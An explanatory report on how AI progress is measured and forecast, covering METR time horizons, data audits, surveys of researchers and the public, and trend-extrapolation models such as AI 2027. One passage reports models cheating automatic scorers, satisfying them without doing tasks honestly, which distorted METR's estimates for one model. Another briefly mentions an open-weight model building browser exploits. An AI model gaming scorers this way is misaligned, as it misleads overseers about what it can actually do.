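METR then fits a trend to the leading models' horizons, as researchers do for training compute. In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026. On the new set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude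 Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts:

| Models released since | Published | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | March 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2019 | January 2026, enlarged set | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | January 2026, enlarged set | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | January 2026, enlarged set | 89 days | 17-fold |

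The fastest estimated growth rate is based on the fewest models. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of the same release, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, or about sevenfold growth a year.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the calculation that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest rate in the table, and it matters far less than the shortage of long tasks.

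METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR also needs enough tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

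Cheating can make an even larger difference. Models sometimes find a way to satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. Scoring such a run as a success or a failure means assuming whether the model could have done the task honestly, and the run gives little evidence of that.

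Time horizons are also an uneven unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the performance of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. The paper found that among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

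Leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 and o1, whose horizon Lee puts at about 40 minutes, so METR's chart probably overstates how much they improved in those 21 months. It is less likely to overstate progress since then, because Fithian finds a nearly steady relation above 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months. This estimate is crude because it uses only two models, but it is well below the original seven months and does not depend on the range where the chart probably overstates progress.

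In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. Most of them attended highly ranked universities, and METR thinks its times are probably longer than those of experts who know the project. If all the times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. That is possible for the longest tasks, where most of the times are estimates. The doubling time is therefore more trustworthy than the horizons themselves, at least for horizons well below the length of the longest tasks in the set.

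METR revised the plot again on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

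### An audit of the evidence

When a test changes, its old and new scores may not be comparable on one chart. Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data did not support the calculation. He instead published *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the data covering 62 AI systems and evidence available by 12 August 2026.

Costa wanted to relate capability to training compute, but he found both a METR horizon and a compute estimate for only seven of the 62 systems. He found horizons for 26 and compute estimates for 43. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers do not release the parameters, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no METR horizon.

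Costa's data lacks horizons for open-weight systems partly because of how he chose it. According to its log, METR published horizons for several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The missing compute figures for recent closed models are a more serious problem, since they result from the same secrecy that means researchers must estimate training compute. A curve fitted to the seven complete cases could not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods or more computation at the time of answering.

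Costa then compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original and its enlarged set of tasks. If the change had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line fitted to the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old ones would have a slope of 1. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old set therefore corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months without any change in the models. Some of the apparent acceleration between METR's two publications could come from the change in tasks.

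With only seven models, Costa could reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models measured on both sets, if the new models were as spread out and as noisy as the seven. His result is a reason to check before joining two versions of a chart, but it is too imprecise to use as a conversion rate.

The choice of scale can also change the conclusion. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the logistic scale that the ECI uses, the slope was 0.976, so the new test looked like the old one with every score shifted down by about the same amount. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.984, as if the new test had nearly doubled the differences between models. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, so neither slope shows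 that the two tests measure the same ability.

In the audit, 52 of the 71 substantive measurements, or 73.2%, come from METR. Costa seems to have counted 26 systems twice, once for the 50% horizon and once for the 80% horizon. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58%. Costa also acknowledges that he picked the sample by hand. His point about independence still holds, because METR's measurements share tasks, baselines and a fitting method, and an error in any of these would affect all the measurements. The number of models on the chart therefore makes the trend look better confirmed than it is.

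### Is the gap closing?

Many people use capability data to judge whether a rival country or smaller developers are catching up. Fogelson and colleagues show that two reasonable measures of the same models can lead to opposite conclusions.

One comparison is between a frontier developer that triples its spending on training compute each year and a developer whose budget stays fixed. For both, cheaper hardware raises effective compute 1.36-fold a year and better methods raise it 2.8-fold. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.8-fold a year and the frontier developer's 11.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows 55% as fast as the frontier developer's, since ln 3.8 / ln 11.4 ≈ 0.55.

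They start both developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023 and apply METR's original trend and curve, with a doubling every seven months and a one-hour horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their constants give these results:

| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
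| 10 | about 14,300 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

These numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. Both measures come from the same curve, but between year 5 and year 10 the gap in horizon grows from 35 hours to more than 14,000 hours, while the gap in success on one-hour tasks shrinks from about 27 percentage points to less than three.

The difference is that a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, if performance never falls with more compute and both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On measures with no upper limit, provided that growth is regular, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which is itself extremely slow. The time horizon grows faster than that, and so does an index that rises in proportion to the logarithm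 of compute, as the ECI roughly does. On these measures, the developer that increases its spending keeps a lead.

The right measure depends on the use. A company that has a person check an hour's worth of work at a time may hardly notice the difference between success rates of 97% and 99.97%. The difference matters more if nobody checks the work and each failure is serious, because the cheaper model fails about a hundred times as often. For a dangerous capability, a fixed level may be enough to do harm, and the frontier's lead then offers little protection. Stewart reports an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. It did not manage the same with Chrome.

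A gap can also be measured in time, as the number of months another developer takes to match a result. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. At 14 ECI points a year, a three-month gap equals about 3.5 points. At a four-month doubling time, the leader's horizon is about 1.7 times as long as that of a model three months behind.

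A short lag is consistent with the calculation by Fogelson and colleagues, because the makers of open-weight models do not have fixed budgets. In the example used for that calculation, the weaker developer's lag grows to more than two years by year 5. Emberson's average is also over a year old, and a model can match the leader on common benchmarks but be further behind on work they do not cover.

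### Test scores and useful work

METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that can score the result, while most jobs are messier. Witkin and METR both note that the tasks involve no cooperation or competition and seldom punish mistakes. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when it judged the whole piece of work instead of using an automatic score. A similar gap appears on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that the software's maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

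OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the company's own research work to estimate how often its agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied greatly by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

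On METR's curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on about 80% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's own tasks of about that length. The comparison is loose, because the models and tasks differ and OpenAI's figures are self-reported, but the difference is large. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and extrapolations from the ECI greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research.

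Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. That conclusion is less secure because it again depends on the measure, in this case the success rate chosen. If METR's usual curve also describes OpenAI's tasks, the length of task that the agents complete 50% of the time has doubled roughly twice in the seven months since March, which is close to METR's own pace. OpenAI's data support the claim that agents perform at a much lower level on real work, but don't establish whether they are improving more slowly there.

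METR has also tried to measure useful work in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

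Each agent could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The result comes from a single project that was already highly optimised, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain. Unlike a pass mark, however, it shows how much an agent adds to work that experts have already done well.

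The November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a program can check each answer, but an expert may need months to find out whether a research idea was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work of this kind is needed.

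## What do surveys of experts, firms and the public add?

Surveys can show what a group believes, how much its members disagree and how fast they change their minds. The results don't prove that those beliefs are correct, because experts can share a mistake, and nobody can check a prediction about 2040 until then.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, treats their forecasts as rough estimates but gives two reasons for running the surveys in the group's *FAQ*. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about a catastrophe, and a survey can show whether that is true. Second, policy depends on guesses about the future, even when nobody states them. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Her first reason is stronger because it only requires respondents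 to answer sincerely.

### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it contacted 1,634 authors from two leading conferences, and 21% replied. Since 2023 it has written to every author it can reach from five leading conferences and one leading journal, so the organisers can't pick experts whose views they like.

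The response rate to AI Impacts' survey of experts has fallen as its invitation list has grown. In 2023, AI Impacts had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, or 15%. For the December 2024 edition, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, or about 10%. AI Impacts then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580.

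If only 10% of the people invited to a survey respond, and 51% of them hold a view, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%, depending on what the other 90% think. The result is useful only if the people who replied resemble those who didn't. One reader of Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, doubted that they did, because researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey.

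AI Impacts has fairly good evidence against a large bias of this kind. Its 2023 survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents about $50 regardless of their views. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the whole group.

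The shortage of researchers from frontier companies may matter more for timelines. These companies publish less and less at the six venues, so their staff are probably underrepresented, according to the survey paper. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. If company researchers also expect human-level AI sooner, the survey's dates are later than those the field as a whole expects. Surveying more company researchers would not show whether they know more or have too much faith in their own products.

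### How the question changes the answer

The surveys ask about AI timelines in two ways. Some respondents give the probability that something will happen by a stated year, and others give the year by which it reaches a stated probability. A person with consistent beliefs would describe the same probability curve either way. AI Impacts assigns the two forms at random, so a systematic difference between the groups must come from the question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. Language models mostly drafted their report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under human direction.

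Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose three researchers' curves give probabilities of 95%, 45% and 25% for 2040. The mean is 55% and the median is 45%, so the group reaches 50% before 2040 if the analyst uses the mean, and after 2040 if the analyst uses the median.

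A much larger difference appears between questions about tasks and questions about occupations. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question asks when all occupations will be fully automatable. The table gives the years by which respondents collectively put the chance at 50%:

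| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, therefore argues that the contrast makes no sense. Sarma and colleagues interpret the occupations date as including economic deployment as well as capability. Firms may well take decades to adopt the technology, but the survey question is about when occupations could be automated, even if nobody does so.

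According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. People may think of a task as a short, well-defined exercise and an occupation as everything a person does at work, including what nobody writes down. If so, the gap would resemble the one between benchmark scores and useful work, but the surveys do not test this explanation. Quoting 2042 alone omits the same survey's other answer, which is 56 years later.

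The direction of change is more informative than either date. The questions barely change between editions, and both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. An error that affects every edition equally would not affect this change. But the group of respondents does vary, most of all in 2023, when AI Impacts drew them from six venues instead of two.

Opinion has not always moved in this direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the shift to be statistically significant.

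Framing also matters for the surveys' best-known result. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024 that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across the three versions of the question in 2024, about half gave at least 10% and a quarter gave at least 25%. The wording covers more than extinction, and some respondents' comments suggest that they had other outcomes in mind.

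People also find small probabilities hard to express. AI Impacts cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which some people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower than people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts knows of no other study that has found this effect, and points out that someone who means one in a million would more naturally round to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Although the surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, they give little support for putting it at 10%.

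### Answers that were 21 months old

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It had collected answers for the previous edition in October 2023 and published them three months later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). When researchers gave the 2042 date, OpenAI's o1 led the Epoch Capabilities Index and had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. Four months before AI Impacts published their answers, METR put a model's horizon at 16 hours or more.

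Because of the delay, Sarma and colleagues were still citing 2047 in early 2026 as the result of the most recent large survey. Researchers had given AI Impacts an earlier date more than a year before, but nobody outside the project could cite it. The five-year difference is small compared with the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but the delay matters more to a reader who wants to know what researchers believe now.

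That cannot be worked out from the old answers. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for every task moved 12 years earlier. Over the next 14 months, it moved another five years earlier. If it had kept moving at the slower rate until September 2026, it would have reached about 2034. At the faster rate, it would have reached 2024, which had already passed.

In a more recent poll, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers an easier question. The poll ran in the first nine days of October 2026 and is described in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report by Playtech. It covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years.

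Two-thirds of the sample therefore expected AGI within five years or thought it was already here. The poll's definition of AGI does not require AI to do every task or to cost less than human workers, so the result does not show that AI Impacts' date has moved by a decade. With 103 people in the sample, the 22% also has a margin of about eight percentage points either way from sampling error alone. The poll is weak evidence that researchers' timelines have shortened since 2024.

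### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids long delays by surveying a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) aims to track what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The institute also surveys superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records. Surveying the same people over time helps to show whether results changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

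In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would exist. It defined AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

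People who quote the 2050 date can easily leave out its condition, that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. Someone who holds both views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and reaches 50% only some years later. This calculation is approximate for the panel as a whole, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

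It is also unclear whether the panel is more cautious than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The panel's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work. But it also sets a high standard of performance and refers to occupations, and AI Impacts' respondents gave later dates when asked about occupations.

The institute had to correct the wording of one early result. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's first report on his blog, wrote that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of the report's fastest scenario by 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, includes a reader's account of the correction. The institute had instead asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario, and the average answer was 23%.

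An expert could answer 23% for two different reasons. One might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panelist recognises it. Another might be certain that progress will be middling, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The second expert gives the rapid scenario almost no chance, so the answer can't be read as the probability of that scenario. Asking about the panel's later verdict lets the institute settle questions that have no objective test, but it makes the answers harder to interpret.

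Averages also hide how much the experts disagree. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the top quarter of experts forecast that AI-discovered drugs would make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the bottom quarter forecast 10%. Most experts expect slower progress than the heads of frontier companies, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

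### Checking the panel's forecasts

Forecasts about the next few months can be checked. In its April survey, the institute asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. This is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, and it was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

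METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. The 50% horizon is usually about five times the 80% horizon, so this implies an 80% horizon of roughly three hours or more. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, the 80% horizon had therefore approached or passed the level that all three groups expected for the end of December.

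The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's original trend from 2019. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the same measure. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to about six hours by the end of the year. The panel seems to have expected progress at the older rate, although recent models were already improving faster.

The longer-range forecasts were more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Even if the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by about September 2027. Experts may have expected progress to slow, or they may have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks reliably.

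The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If median forecasts were well calibrated, about half of the outcomes would exceed them. If outcomes keep falling on the same side of the median, that is a reason to adjust the next forecast. However, results from related benchmarks often rise together, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results.

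Experts who have underestimated benchmark scores could still be right about jobs or drug sales, because models have done much worse on messy, real work than on benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues note that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated its forecasters are. The same applies to model-based timelines, most of which gave earlier dates than the 2023 survey. Funders who rely on expert opinion can at least use the panel's short-range forecasts to find out which experts to trust on benchmarks.

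### Counting the users

Respondents to surveys about current AI use don't have to predict anything, but their answers still depend on how the questions are worded. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services. It then started asking whether they had used AI in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

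Under the new wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Suppose the last figure under the old wording had been 10%. A chart that joined the two series would show use more than doubling in less than a year, even though the share measured with the same question rose by less than a quarter. The safest solution is to start a new line in November 2025 and compare growth only within each line.

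A statistical agency can connect two such series by asking each question to a random half of the firms for a while. If the new wording gave 18% and the old one 10%, analysts could multiply the earlier figures by 1.8. That ratio would be right for the months of overlap, but it might be too low for earlier years if firms started using AI in their offices before they used it in their products.

The Census Bureau's 22% is also far below Stanford HAI's figure of 88% for organizational adoption, but the two figures come from different samples. The Census Bureau's covers American firms, most of which are very small. Neither figure measures how much work AI does.

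Questions about frequency come closer to measuring this. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Frequent use can keep rising after most people have tried AI, when the share who have ever used it can't grow much more. Respondents still have to remember how often they used AI and recognise it inside other software. Usage records avoid both problems, and Epoch AI has built an explorer of ChatGPT use from the metadata of 8.3 million messages. But those records cover only ChatGPT, so someone who switches to Claude looks the same in them as someone who stops using AI.

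## How does a measured trend become a forecast?

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a current value, a doubling time and a finish line. For METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, the calculation is

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so reaching it takes about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). Counting from April 2026 gives these dates:

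| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 1.7 years | December 2027 |
| 4 months | later estimates, published in 2026 | 2.3 years | August 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's original trend since 2019 | 4.1 years | spring 2030 |

The dates are more than two years apart, although all three doubling times are based largely on METR's measurements. The starting value matters less, since a true horizon of 32 hours for the model would make each date only one doubling time earlier.

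### What the calculation assumes

A model with a 50% horizon of a working year would still fail at half of its year-long projects. METR's 80% horizons are about a fifth as long, so waiting for 80% success would add about 2.3 doublings, or nine months at the four-month rate. The gap between horizons at different success rates can be much larger. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that at the end of 2026, the 50% horizon will be years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but the 90% horizon will be only hours or days. A model could therefore pass the 2,000-hour mark on these tasks before the earliest date in the table and still be unreliable on a month's work.

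The calculation also assumes that METR's tasks are representative of real work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours. Reaching a working year from there would take almost ten doublings. At four months per doubling, that would happen around the end of 2029, 16 months later than the table's date for the same rate.

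Using a working year as the threshold is an assumption that METR's data do not confirm. In *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asks whether automating programming would take an 80% horizon of one month or one of 100 years. These are about ten doublings apart, or 3.4 years if the horizon doubles every four months. The choice of threshold can move the forecast date further than the choice between the fastest and slowest doubling times in the table.

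Finally, the forecast depends on the trend continuing. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. The faster growth that began in 2024 was a little over two years old in April 2026, so by this rule it would continue just about long enough for seven doublings at four months each.

They also give a reason why growth might speed up. If models will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some date, and the doublings must get shorter on the way there. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 1.7 years instead of 2.3, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve in his forecast with a steady exponential, his date for automated coding moved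 five years later, to 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time with the steady exponential moved the date to 2030.

### From brain comparisons to measured capabilities

Earlier forecasters had no such capability trend to extend, so some used the human brain as the benchmark for AI to reach. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, written for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the brain, then projected when a developer could afford that much. Cotra based the projection on measurements of the price of computation, spending on training and the rate of algorithmic progress. She combined these into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

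Cotra's forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close, but she underestimated algorithmic progress, according to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander that a reader quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). She assumed that methods improved by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over six years, 30% a year multiplies effective compute by about 5, and 200% a year multiplies it by about 730. Her estimate came mainly from one study of how much less compute later methods needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Progress on that easy task was much slower than progress at the frontier. A model with many parts can therefore depend on one or two numbers, as a critic writing as Nostalgebraist had already pointed out about Cotra's model.

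Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept the comparison with the brain and added a feedback loop. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to increase to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. In the model, automated tasks add to the research effort, which improves the methods. Better methods raise effective compute, which automates more tasks. Each further improvement needs more research than the last, so the loop does not necessarily accelerate.

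With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithmic progress, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. The feedback could shorten the time between AI that helps researchers slightly and AI that replaces them to a few years. Sarma and colleagues caution that the result depends mostly on how fast and how completely AI can automate research tasks, and that these two numbers are among the least certain in the model.

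The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, based its forecast on measured capabilities instead of the brain. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so good that the leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. It then estimates how quickly the leading developer will reach that level, using projections of the developer's compute and staff and a rate of software progress. Eli Lifland, another researcher at the project, told Epoch AI that the team took this rate from the ECI.

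The ECI combines the effects of compute and better methods, so the modellers have to separate them. In the August 2026 version, the leading score is 161 and rises by 15 points a year, and every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. If that number is 10 and training compute grows fivefold a year, compute adds about seven points a year, which leaves eight for better methods. Those eight points are equivalent to a 6.3-fold increase in compute each year. If a tenfold increase in compute added 15 points instead, better methods would account for only 4.5 points a year, equivalent to a twofold increase in compute.

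The next stage after coding is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It matters because automated programmers still have to wait for scarce compute to run their experiments. In the team's median case from December 2025, better taste alone did not cause runaway acceleration, because each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. The doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. The team calls many of its parameter values intuitive guesses, so these percentages describe the researchers' uncertainty, not observed frequencies.

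### Extrapolating the speed-up of programmers

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways of setting the milestone. One uses revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In its simplest form, the calculation is

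time needed = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target would take 4.2 doublings, which gives a date of about May 2028. The target is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the current value is much harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027.

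Self-reports have been badly wrong before. In an earlier METR trial, reported in 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have changed a lot since, but the trial is still a reason to distrust the staff survey. Lifland and colleagues reply that employees probably do overestimate their uplift, but that this bias affects the doubling time much less unless it has been growing.

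A reader of the update raised the deeper objection that someone who works 20 times as fast with AI may still be indispensable, because the AI may be unable to do anything without them. The full model partly addresses this by estimating when AI could do every coding task, but the estimate is based on the shape of a curve that has no observations near its end.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift values.

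### How the forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project is unusual in having published enough numerical predictions for its forecast to be checked. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, coding is fully automated by early 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

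To update the scenario, they stretch the time since its publication:

new date = 2025.25 + (date in the scenario − 2025.25) / pace

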